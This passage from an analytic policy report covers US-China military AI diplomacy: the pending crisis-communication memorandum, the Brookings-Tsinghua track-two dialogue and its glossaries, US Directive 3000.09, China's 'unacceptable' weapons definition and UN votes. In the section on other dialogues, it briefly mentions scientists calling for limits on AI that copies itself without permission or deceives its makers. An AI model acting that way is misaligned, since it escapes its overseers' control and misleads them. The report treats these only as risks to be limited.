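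AI could make the Chinese objection stronger. If Chinese officers think incident rules would make it safer for the United States to send drone swarms close to their coast, they may prefer to leave the risk in place. The PLA has not said this publicly about AI, but such reasoning would fit its attitude to patrols by crewed ships and aircraft.

### The memorandum and the reported visit

The two militaries promised in September 2026 to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives none of the memorandum's terms, and neither government has published a draft. The release adds only that the militaries will keep cooperating on the search for the remains of American soldiers in China.

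It is therefore unknown whether the memorandum would create a new line or improve an old one, how quickly someone would have to answer, or whether it mentions uncrewed craft. The two countries have made similar agreements before. In 2015 their militaries agreed on procedures for using the telephone link in a crisis, and in November 2025 Hegseth announced after meeting Dong that the countries would set up military-to-military channels, according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. The memorandum will add little if it only repeats that communication is good. The old channels failed mainly because China chose not to use them, and better equipment would not fix that.

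The memorandum seems to be unsigned as of early December. On 10 October Chen said the PLA was ready to carry out the presidents' agreements, according to a Xinhua report cited by the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. Five weeks later, the Russian magazine *Profile* cited a *South China Morning Post* report that negotiations were moving slowly because of disagreements inside the Trump administration. The negotiators were trying to finish before the Shenzhen summit. The *Global Times* article of 20 November covers both the summit and recent military contacts but does not mention a signing.

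The report of American infighting is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the infighting is an obstacle this time, as well as China.

Hegseth's next visit to China would be an obvious occasion to sign. In mid-November Chen was asked about reports that Hegseth and the head of Indo-Pacific Command might soon go there, and he neither confirmed nor denied the trip (Global Times, 2026). There seems to be no public sign since then that either man has gone.

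## What do unofficial dialogues contribute?

Only unofficial dialogues are publicly known to have brought Americans and Chinese together to discuss accidents involving military AI in any detail. They have produced a few shared principles, two glossaries and some joint papers. They may also have made the Lima statement on nuclear weapons easier for China to accept, though nobody has published evidence that they brought it about.

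*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of unofficial dialogues at think tanks and universities. The main one on military AI is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The idea for the dialogue came out of a session on AI at a forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion among participants, Xiao Qian of CISS recalls that Brookings then approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, about holding talks. The first meeting was in October. According to the South China Morning Post, Fu led the dialogue with John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. Colin Kahl, who had run policy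 at the Pentagon under Biden, later took over the American team.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, says the founders worried that each country would build up military AI without understanding what the other was doing. He also thought it made sense to begin with two countries because, in his view, the useful rules on nuclear weapons first took shape between two powers and then spread to others.

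The teams meet about twice a year in third countries, and they met online during the pandemic. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). More than 40 people attended the fourteenth, in Munich in February (CISS, 2026). Participants have included AI specialists, cybersecurity scholars, a designer of wargames and former officials.

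The dialogue has some ties to the two governments. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that the two institutes invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, so officials could follow the talks without taking a position. The money came from private sources, and Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* credits the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which belongs to the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest and his family.

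The agenda has moved away from weapons. Early rounds covered how an AI-enabled weapon identifies targets, what data its makers train it on and whether its use is lawful. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, the exercises concerned threats from non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to CISS's report (2025), though the teams also discussed AI and nuclear weapons. The Munich round focused on loss of control and misuse by non-state actors. The governments have moved in the same direction. Both shifts probably happened because the two sides can agree more easily about threats from non-state actors than about each other's weapons. If the experts stop discussing weapons in detail, it is unclear who else will.

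### Memos and imagined accidents

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos setting out its understanding of the subject. Meserole thinks the most useful ones dealt with failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong.

If American officers believe that Chinese engineers do not realise how badly an image-recognition system can fail in fog, they will expect China to put such a system into service early, and they may cut short their own testing to keep up. Chinese officers may reason the same way about the Americans. A memo showing that the other side's experts know about the problem removes one excuse for rushing. Meserole says the memos helped participants argue against people who wanted to field military AI before it was ready. However, a memo from scholars cannot show that the PLA or the Pentagon tests its systems in fog.

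Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios. They began as simple hypothetical cases, and even the first attempt included the use of nuclear weapons. The two sides took turns choosing the cases. When they could meet in person, they moved on to games with Americans and Chinese on the same team, trying to understand how a mistake by an AI-enabled system could escalate a conventional war. Other cases involved disinformation, autonomous weapons in space and the deep ocean, and language models that advise commanders in battle.

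Schneider took care that nobody could tell whether the country in a scenario was China or the United States, so that people could discuss an accident without defending their own government. Each team tended to write about what it feared most, so its choice of scenarios was also informative. She has not said publicly what those fears were.

Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who took part in the games, recalls that almost everyone kept stressing the need for a human in the loop. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the scenarios concerned accidents that neither country would want and so were likely to bring out common ground. A game in which each side played itself, with Taiwan at stake, would be a harder test.

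### Two glossaries

The teams found early on that they used the same words differently, so they set up a working group on terms. Xiao and Zhu write that the group reached "consensus on 25 terms", but the consensus was probably on which terms to define, because each team published its own definitions. The American definitions are in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese ones are in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Both teams drew heavily on their governments' documents, but neither glossary is official.

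The entries on weapons show how much the definitions differ:

| Term | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator | No single definition; the team quotes a Chinese government paper that would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones |
| "Unacceptable" autonomous weapon | No such category | A weapon that is lethal, acts without human control for the whole mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways people cannot predict |
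| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to be sure the attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon that they have trained on | A person confirms the machine's work at critical points, such as verifying the target and before a strike |

The Chinese team's idea of human control is stricter than the American one, but the category of weapons that China would ban is very narrow. A hypothetical drone illustrates both points. It circles over an area, finds enemy radars by their signals and dives into them. The officer who launches it has trained on it, has good evidence that only military radars operate there, and can call it back. By the American definitions, the drone is an autonomous weapon but arguably under meaningful human control. By the Chinese definition, it probably isn't under human control, because nobody confirms each strike. It still isn't "unacceptable"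 by the five Chinese criteria, because the officer can stop it.

The two glossaries are useful because the Lima and Shenzhen statements leave "human control" undefined. An official who read both glossaries would know to ask what the term meant before signing a promise that used it. Dong Ting, who joined the Chinese team through the working group, says the group was trying to find out how each country's technology and security culture shaped its view of meaningful human control, as well as looking for a common definition.

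The work has been slow. In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 more terms, on AI risks, and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American team added one more in January 2026. Xiao was encouraged that the five long-established nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after what she described as ten years of difficult discussion. At that pace, though, the AI glossary will lag well behind the technology.

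### What the teams agreed, and where they part

In spring 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, Brookings described what the two teams had agreed on. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. They also agreed that such weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The point about oversight is the loosest, since each country can decide how much control is "appropriate".

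In the joint paper *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides a crisis into four phases. If a software error made a drone boat fire on a patrol ship and kill sailors, the error would be the initiation, the firing the action, the deaths the effect, and the other navy's next move the response. Governments cannot regulate every possible cause, so Sisson suggests ranking them by probability multiplied by seriousness, by the number of foreseeable scenarios, or by how soon the technology will be ready. She concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities.

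Kahl, Sun and Xiao each wrote a response. Kahl explains that arms control would be hard because an inspector could not easily tell military software from civilian software, or a drone that uses AI from one that does not. Giving inspectors enough access to check would expose the systems to spying. He therefore wants the governments to begin with modest "no-regrets" steps, which would be worth taking even if nothing larger followed.

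Sun is more interested in limits. He wants the major powers to agree on which military uses of AI to prohibit, and to restrain an arms race that he thinks is already starting. He also challenges language that both governments favour, arguing that in many systems with a nominal human in the loop, the person merely gives formal approval. He thinks a state should have to demonstrate that its human control is genuine.

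Xiao puts the political relationship first. She describes a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and she criticises American export controls and technology alliances for deepening it. In her view, "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward". By contrast, R. David Edelman of MIT, an American participant, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

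This disagreement matters because waiting for trust could take a very long time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, when trust was low, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In practice the two positions are closer than they look, since Xiao also recommends starting with exchanges on less sensitive subjects such as AI safety practices. The discussion continued in September 2026 with Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which presents one American and one Chinese perspective.

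### Other dialogues

Several other dialogues deal with war between the two countries, though AI is only part of their agenda:

- **Strategic security:** The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, meets every year with the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies. Their fifteenth round, in Guizhou in October 2025, brought former officials and experts together to discuss preventing crises in the Indo-Pacific, according to National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*.
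- **Nuclear stability:** The Grandview Institute in Beijing and Inter Mediate, a British mediation group, run a dialogue on nuclear deterrence. At its third meeting the participants discussed AI's effect on nuclear security and considered taking the subject to all five long-established nuclear powers, CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supported the event, reports.
- **Nuclear policy:** The Pacific Forum's nuclear talks resumed in Shanghai in March 2024.

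Scientists hold separate dialogues on AI safety. The best known, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading computer scientists from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they called for limits on AI that copies itself without permission, deceives its makers, carries out serious cyberattacks or helps people design weapons of mass destruction. These limits concern military matters only marginally. The scientists were not discussing questions such as how a navy should use a targeting system, which few of them would have the expertise to answer.

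Scientists also have trouble discussing military subjects. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the American AI policy institute IAPS, notes that governments may have security reasons to keep their offensive AI capabilities secret. A researcher can explain how a model might deceive its testers without revealing anything about a weapon, but explaining how a missile selects its target may be a crime.

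### How private talks can reach policy

The simplest contribution of unofficial dialogues is to test language. A participant proposes a sentence, and colleagues from the other country say which words their government could not accept. The group revises it, and each team reports home. Officials can then use the result if they like it or deny any involvement if they don't, which Edelman calls "total deniability". He adds that people in government have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so they depend on outsiders for these.

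Dialogues can also correct mistakes about what the other side thinks. Americans in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had the impression that their Chinese colleagues doubted whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most tasks, would arrive soon or at all. Dong explained in January 2025 that many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five years but doubted that language models were the only path. Schneider said that leaders' beliefs about AI matter in a crisis because they may hand strategic decisions to a machine they think is good enough to make them. An American planner who thought China had dismissed the possibility of artificial general intelligence could badly misjudge that risk.

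Participants can carry what they learn into later jobs. NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) describes a programme with CISS that brings together younger scholars from both countries. In the AI dialogue, however, the known moves have mostly been from government into the dialogue. Kahl came from the Pentagon, and both Edelman and Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre, had worked in the White House. It is harder to find a participant who later negotiated with China for the government. China has at least built up a group of specialists. Xiao said in 2025 that nearly 30 Chinese experts had contributed to the project, and that they met among themselves between rounds.

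Finally, unofficial dialogues can carry messages when officials are not talking. The best recent example is the Shanghai nuclear meeting, which took place while official nuclear talks were making no progress. Two American delegates later told Reuters that the Chinese participants had said China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, because it was confident of winning there without nuclear weapons. Such an assurance is not binding and might be wrong or insincere, but American officials could compare it with their own intelligence, which is better than having nothing from Beijing. Xiao and Zhu say the AI dialogue also held two rounds a year through the worst period in relations, but they do not describe any message it carried.

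### Did track two prepare the Lima statement?

In January 2025 Kahl said that agreement on human control of nuclear launch decisions had emerged in the dialogue, and that participants were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle. He came close to claiming credit but did not say the presidents had got the principle from the dialogue. Forrest, whose foundation had paid for much of the work, went further and traced the presidents' statement to the glossary. A commentary in China-US Focus claims more broadly that track two laid "an important foundation" for talks between the governments.

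The timing fits Kahl's account. Brookings published the experts' agreement about seven months before Lima, so Chinese scholars had accepted the principle when their government was still reluctant to do so.

The wording also suggests a link between the unofficial dialogue and the presidents' statement. The experts wrote that humans must "maintain control over and be responsible for the final decision", and the presidents affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision. Both texts are much narrower than the American policy of 2022. But officials looking for something both presidents could accept might have narrowed the American wording on their own.

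Other dates suggest that unofficial dialogues did not play a large role. Washington had adopted its policy two years before Lima, so it did not need scholars to suggest one. Sullivan and Wang had been handling the question since November 2023. In September 2024, five months after Brookings announced the experts' agreement, China declined to endorse a similar provision in Seoul, so expert agreement alone was not enough to change Xi's mind. Forrest's claim about the glossary is the weakest, because the teams published the glossary less than three months before Lima and the presidents defined none of their terms.

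The government could also have influenced the scholars. Chinese officials may have already decided that they could accept the principle, and then let scholars raise it first. The scholars' agreement would then be an early sign of the government's position rather than a reason for it.

The evidence that could settle this is not public. The dialogue's own records would show when the teams first wrote the principle down, and the summary reports that CISS sent to the government would show whether the principle reached officials. The most valuable evidence would be an account from a Chinese official who advised Xi before Lima, explaining where the wording came from. For now, the most likely explanation is that the dialogue played a modest role, making it easier for China to agree by showing that China's own experts saw no harm in the idea.

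### Approval, secrecy and access

Chinese scholars generally need permission to take part in talks like these, and a careless remark can damage their careers. Americans therefore cannot always tell whether a Chinese colleague is offering a personal view or an approved one. Still, Chinese participants do not all repeat a script, though they can probably disagree more safely about the future of technology than about military doctrine. At the 2025 event, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, and Xiao told the audience that experts in China were fiercely divided on the question.

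The most serious limit is the lack of information about the PLA. When a journalist asked the same panel how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were "still waiting" for comparable documents from China. Serving PLA officers seldom speak freely to foreigners, so scholars have to fill the gap as well as they can. CISS does have some contact with the Chinese military. Experts from the PLA's National Defense University attended its seminar on AI risks in May 2026, according to CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026). Some of what these experts say may reach Americans second-hand.

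Secrecy makes the dialogue's results hard to judge. The teams published nothing for the first few years. Meserole defends this because it reduced the pressure on participants and helped them trust one another. He also found that dinners and side conversations helped a great deal to build personal relationships. He may be right about the early years, but a track-two dialogue on the digital economy, which also meets off the record, has published joint recommendations and the names of its delegates (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *Consensus Agreement*, 2025). The AI teams could do something similar without revealing who said what.

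American participants have a different problem, which is getting officials to listen. Kahl worked for Biden, and Hass and Edelman worked for Barack Obama. That experience helps them understand how governments make decisions, but it may not make Trump's officials more willing to hear them. Edelman concedes that track two can never have more access than official talks, but he hopes it can offer better ideas.

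Beijing's attention is just as hard to win. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top" in China, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Scholars in unofficial dialogues can prepare proposals but cannot signal that approval.

Travel and funding attract political suspicion in both countries. In 2018 and 2019 American authorities cancelled or reviewed the visas of some Chinese scholars of international relations because they suspected links to Chinese intelligence. In December 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for a conflict research group, and held him for more than 1,000 days. Meeting in Munich or Dubai avoids some of these risks, but funding is harder to protect. The Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue stopped in 2019 after the first Trump administration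 withdrew its funding, and in 2018 the University of Texas at Austin turned down money from CUSEF after a senator objected to the foundation's links with the Chinese government. Private donors such as Minderoo shield a dialogue from budget cuts, but they have their own causes to promote.

Participants know that many people consider these dialogues a waste of time. CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (May 2026) included a segment on whether track two is "merely talking". In 2025, Xiao defended the work by saying that scholars should study the dangers before governments are ready to discuss them, although she admitted that tension between the two countries had limited what the dialogue achieved. Hass says progress is "jagged", with several meetings that seem to produce nothing followed by one that produces a lot. This is plausible, but it makes a failing dialogue hard to tell from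 one that is about to succeed.

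## How do American and Chinese positions on military AI differ?

The United States has detailed rules for its own autonomous weapons and opposes international ones. China calls for international rules but has published very little about the rules its own forces follow. Both governments accept that people must answer for what a weapon does, and neither position would ban a weapon that either country is known to have. American policy is changing quickly because Trump has told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and revise their main directive on autonomy.

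### The American rules on autonomy

The central American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

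"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. American diplomats have defended the vagueness, arguing that the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. A crew defending a ship from missiles has seconds to decide, while an officer sending a drone over a town may have hours. The Pentagon also chose "judgment" over "control". A person need not approve each shot if an officer has already judged where, when and against what to use the weapon.

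The directive is stricter about procedure. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They check whether engineers have tested the weapon in realistic conditions, whether its use would be lawful, and whether it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish its task within the intended time and area. Defensive guns such as the Phalanx are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need. The U.S. Congress legislative text *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* concerns telling lawmakers about such waivers. The directive does not apply to cyber tools, so it would not cover an AI agent that strayed into a Chinese command network.

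In February 2023 the State Department proposed similar principles to other countries in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Qi summarises the voluntary declaration as a call to use military AI lawfully, with safeguards against unintended bias, accidents and escalation. More than 50 countries endorsed it under Biden, but China did not. Its standing under Trump is unclear. Qi still cited it in June 2026 as part of the American position, but there is little public sign that Trump's officials have sought more endorsements.

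### Trump's push for speed

In January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. He wanted companies to supply models with no limits on use beyond those set by law, and he considered moving too slowly a greater risk than fielding imperfect systems. By May the department had agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House.

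Trump followed on 5 June with a directive on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to adopt AI faster. He also required AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and held commanders accountable for using them within the law. By controllable he meant that a system can be monitored and, when necessary, corrected. The memorandum does not contain the phrase about human judgement, and it mentions human oversight only in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

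The requirement still applies in the United States because Directive 3000.09 stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it. Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. It was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether Hegseth has issued it since. A new version could tighten the rules or, as Senator Ruben Gallego fears, loosen them. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if it cut testing short or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgement. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

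CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the directive to cover the software that assigns targets to drones. In principle, the directive's definition covers anything that can select and attack targets without further human action, but officials still apply it mainly to drones and similar hardware. Software like Maven now counts as decision support because an officer approves its output. If an armed force removed that officer, the software would be choosing whom to attack, even though the drones would be unchanged.

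In his June memorandum, Trump cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and the guidance attached to it, which explicitly ruled out removing people from the steps that inform and carry out a president's nuclear decision. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annex may keep the old rule. In December 2024, Congress also made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out such a decision. The cancellation has therefore probably not made it more likely that AI could launch an American missile, but Chinese officials can no longer cite the clearest public American promise against this in talks.

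The department's funding and staffing give some idea of its priorities. Its group for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with a $225 million budget, and CSIS puts the request for fiscal year 2027 at roughly $54 billion. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, federal auditors told Congress (Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo sets deadlines for establishing it (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

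### China's official position

China published its position paper on military AI in December 2021 and presented it to a United Nations conference on weapons in Geneva. Chinese diplomats urged all countries, especially the major powers, to develop military AI prudently, keep weapons under human control and avoid seeking absolute military advantage. They also wanted people to bear final responsibility and operators to receive proper training. Much of this could appear in an American document, but the passage on absolute advantage could not, because China directs it mainly at the United States.

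In 2022 Chinese diplomats proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by treaty and regulating "acceptable" ones. A weapon is acceptable if it always stays under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and its use complies with the laws of war. An unacceptable weapon has five traits, including lethality and unpredictable learning, which the Chinese team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue later put in its glossary.

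More recently, Chinese officials have called these ideas "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department explained the phrase at a summit in Spain in February 2026, calling for weapons to remain under human control and for governments to sort AI uses into tiers, with stricter rules for the more dangerous ones (Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*). He added that China would continue "military intelligentization" but would not join an arms race. In October his superior, Sun Xiaobo, summarized the position at the UN in four principles: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation (China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026)).

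China has not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Li promised transparency about China's policy, but an outsider cannot look up who in the PLA must approve an autonomous weapon or what tests it has to pass. The foreign ministry, which does not command the PLA, writes most of the public documents. The principles in them may well reflect real military orders, but outsiders cannot check this from public sources.

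### What PLA writers expect

Chinese military writers use "intelligentized" warfare to mean combat in which AI connects sensors, weapons and commanders, and in which the side that understands the battlefield first has the advantage. The Chinese government said in a 2019 defence white paper that this kind of war was "on the horizon".

PLA writers disagree about how AI will change the role of people in war. Some have predicted a "singularity" on the battlefield, when fighting becomes too fast for the human mind to follow. A commander who insisted on approving each attack would then lose to one who did not. Others want people to plan and machines to carry out the plan, and some worry about poor data and software that fails outside the laboratory. These articles and textbooks are closer to a debate than to orders, so quoting the boldest of them as Chinese policy would be a mistake. Still, the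 singularity argument is hard to reconcile with always keeping weapons under human control, and if PLA planners come to believe the argument, they will have to choose between the two.

American officers face the same choice. They have a written procedure for making it, though Trump wants that procedure to move faster.

### Testing the definitions on a real weapon

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. A radar-hunting drone of this kind falls outside China's ban if an officer can call it back.

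That result might seem reasonable, since the button is a real safeguard. But removing the button changes nothing, as a few other cases show:

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control for the whole mission | Cannot be stopped | Kills indiscriminately | Learns unpredictably | Would China's definition ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that a person can recall | Yes | Arguably | No | No | No | No |
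| The same munition with no radio link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Buried landmine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drone that teaches itself, attacks anyone and cannot be recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is close to a real weapon, Israel's Harpy, which searches for radars without an operator after launch. China bought it in the 1990s. The landmine contains no AI and is included only to show how narrow the definition is, since even a weapon that kills whoever steps on it has only four of the traits.

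A treaty based on this definition would ban almost nothing if a weapon must have all five traits to be covered, as in the table. This is the natural reading, because if one trait were enough, a rifle would be banned just for being lethal. No armed force is known to have a weapon like the one in the last row, and commanders would have little use for a drone that might attack their own troops. The laws of war also already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

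The Chinese definition of an acceptable weapon is much more demanding. The recallable drone meets it only while the radio link works, and an enemy will try to jam the link in any serious war. If the link is jammed, nobody can suspend the drone, so it is no longer acceptable. It is not unacceptable either, because it still attacks only radars and does not learn. Chinese diplomats have not explained what rules should apply to weapons that fit neither category, which would include many of the most likely future weapons.

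Under the American directive, by contrast, the drone is an autonomous weapon with or without a recall button, because it chooses its own target. If an operator had picked out the particular radar beforehand, the drone would be semi-autonomous and face lighter rules. Classifying it as autonomous means senior officials must review it, but does not ban it.

Those officials would probably approve the drone for a narrow use. An officer who sends it for an hour over a stretch of coast with nothing but military radars has exercised some judgement about each thing it might hit. That is much harder to claim if the officer launches 500 of them for a week over a region with airports and weather stations. The directive does not distinguish between the two cases. It also allows a fully autonomous drone to go on attacking after it loses contact, as long as it stays within the limits its commander set.

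The American wording covers far more weapons than the Chinese ban but forbids none of them outright. It is more useful as a guide for engineers and officers, since it calls for testing the software and limiting where and when it may attack. But it is a weak promise to another country, because the United States alone decides what is appropriate and can change that decision.

### The two countries in international forums

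Neither country has been consistent in the international talks. The United States once led the talks but now resists them, while China supports the idea of rules more readily than it supports specific texts.

| Forum | Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on responsible military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Voluntary call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions | For | Abstained |
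| Summit on responsible military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Voluntary blueprint | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote on military AI, November 2025 | 166 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | Against | Not among the five against |
| UN General Assembly vote on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstentions | Against | Not among the nine against |
| Summit on responsible military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration | Did not sign | Did not sign |
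| Review conference on conventional weapons, Geneva, November 2026 | Two more years of talks | Resisted binding rules | Not clear |

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began as a Dutch and South Korean effort to agree on good practice outside the UN. The first summit's text was general enough for both the United States and China to endorse. China did not sign the Seoul text, which included human control over nuclear weapons, a principle it had not yet accepted. By the third summit, the United States had a new government and also declined to sign.

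Geopolitechs relays an explanation of the A Coruña result by Jin Liang, a reporter at *Beijing Daily*. Jin thinks Washington wants to protect its lead and keep its freedom to deploy new systems. According to Jin, China found the principles vague and feared they would entrench Western dominance, but it is also catching up fast and wants room to develop its own weapons. Although Jin is harsher about American motives than Chinese ones, in this account both governments stayed out for much the same reason.

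The change in the American position is clearest in its UN votes. The United States supported a resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024, but a year later it opposed a similar one, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The resolution mostly asked countries to study the subject and meet for three days in 2026, so the United States was objecting to where the talks might lead.

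The General Assembly demanded that human control and oversight continue over nuclear command systems that use AI, according to the United Nations' record of the vote. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China was the only one of the five long-established nuclear powers that did not. This doesn't prove that China takes the danger more seriously, though a Chinese diplomat could present it that way. Britain and France had already made their own commitment to human control, so their votes cannot have meant that they wanted machines to launch missiles. They may have objected to other parts of the text or to the UN taking up the subject, and the same may be true of the United States.

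The United Nations listed China among the eight countries that abstained from a 2023 vote on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has passed a resolution on these weapons every year since. Support remains very broad but slipped a little, to 156 countries in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolutions are not binding. Binding rules would require a treaty, and most of the work toward one takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which limits arms such as blinding lasers.

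The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Before the November 2026 review conference, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on autonomous weapons. They wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. On 21 November, after an all-night session, members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which might not be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might be seen as falling short (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

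Accounts differ on who was responsible for the failure. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, blames Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. Neither blames China. China may really have been flexible, but it also had little reason to object publicly when Russia was already doing so. It could probably accept a treaty that used its own definition. When Chinese diplomats first backed a ban, in 2018, they wanted it to cover the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development.

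During the last days of the conference, Trump was in Shenzhen, where he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent described the understanding with Xi on human involvement. The two positions are compatible, because Trump's government objects to international bodies writing rules for American forces but seems more comfortable with an informal understanding between two presidents. China would rather have the UN write the rules, but it gives up little by this, since a forum that needs consensus is unlikely to produce anything China dislikes.

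### Where the positions overlap

The two governments agree on more than their disputes in these forums suggest. Both accept that the laws of war apply to weapons with AI, that a commander cannot blame a machine for an unlawful attack, and that developers should test a system before soldiers rely on it. Both say that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both also have an interest in keeping the autonomous weapons they are now developing, though neither publicizes it.

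The overlap is less solid where they use the same words for different things:

| Term | In American documents | In Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Judgement about the use of force, which an officer may exercise before launch | Control that lasts throughout, with the power to suspend the weapon |
| Responsible use | Lawful, tested and accountable use | The same, plus restraint in seeking military superiority |
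| Autonomous weapon | Anything that selects and attacks targets without further human action | For the purposes of a ban, only a weapon with all five traits |

The first row alone suggests that China is the stricter party, while the last row alone suggests that the United States is. If the two governments announced a ban on "autonomous weapons without human control", American lawyers would ask whether it covered a whole class of radar-hunting drones, while Chinese lawyers could answer that it covered no weapon in either country's arsenal.

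The deepest disagreement, which the word "responsible" obscures, is over whether a country should use AI to seek military superiority. American officials believe a responsible force can also be a dominant one, and in his June memorandum Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. Four months later, Sun Xiaobo told the UN that no country should use AI to seek "absolute military superiority". This dispute is over the balance of power, so better definitions will not settle it. Chinese leaders are also asking the stronger side to hold back while their own forces catch up, which is one reason American officials tend to discount the request.

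## Why are the talks hard to start and to keep going?

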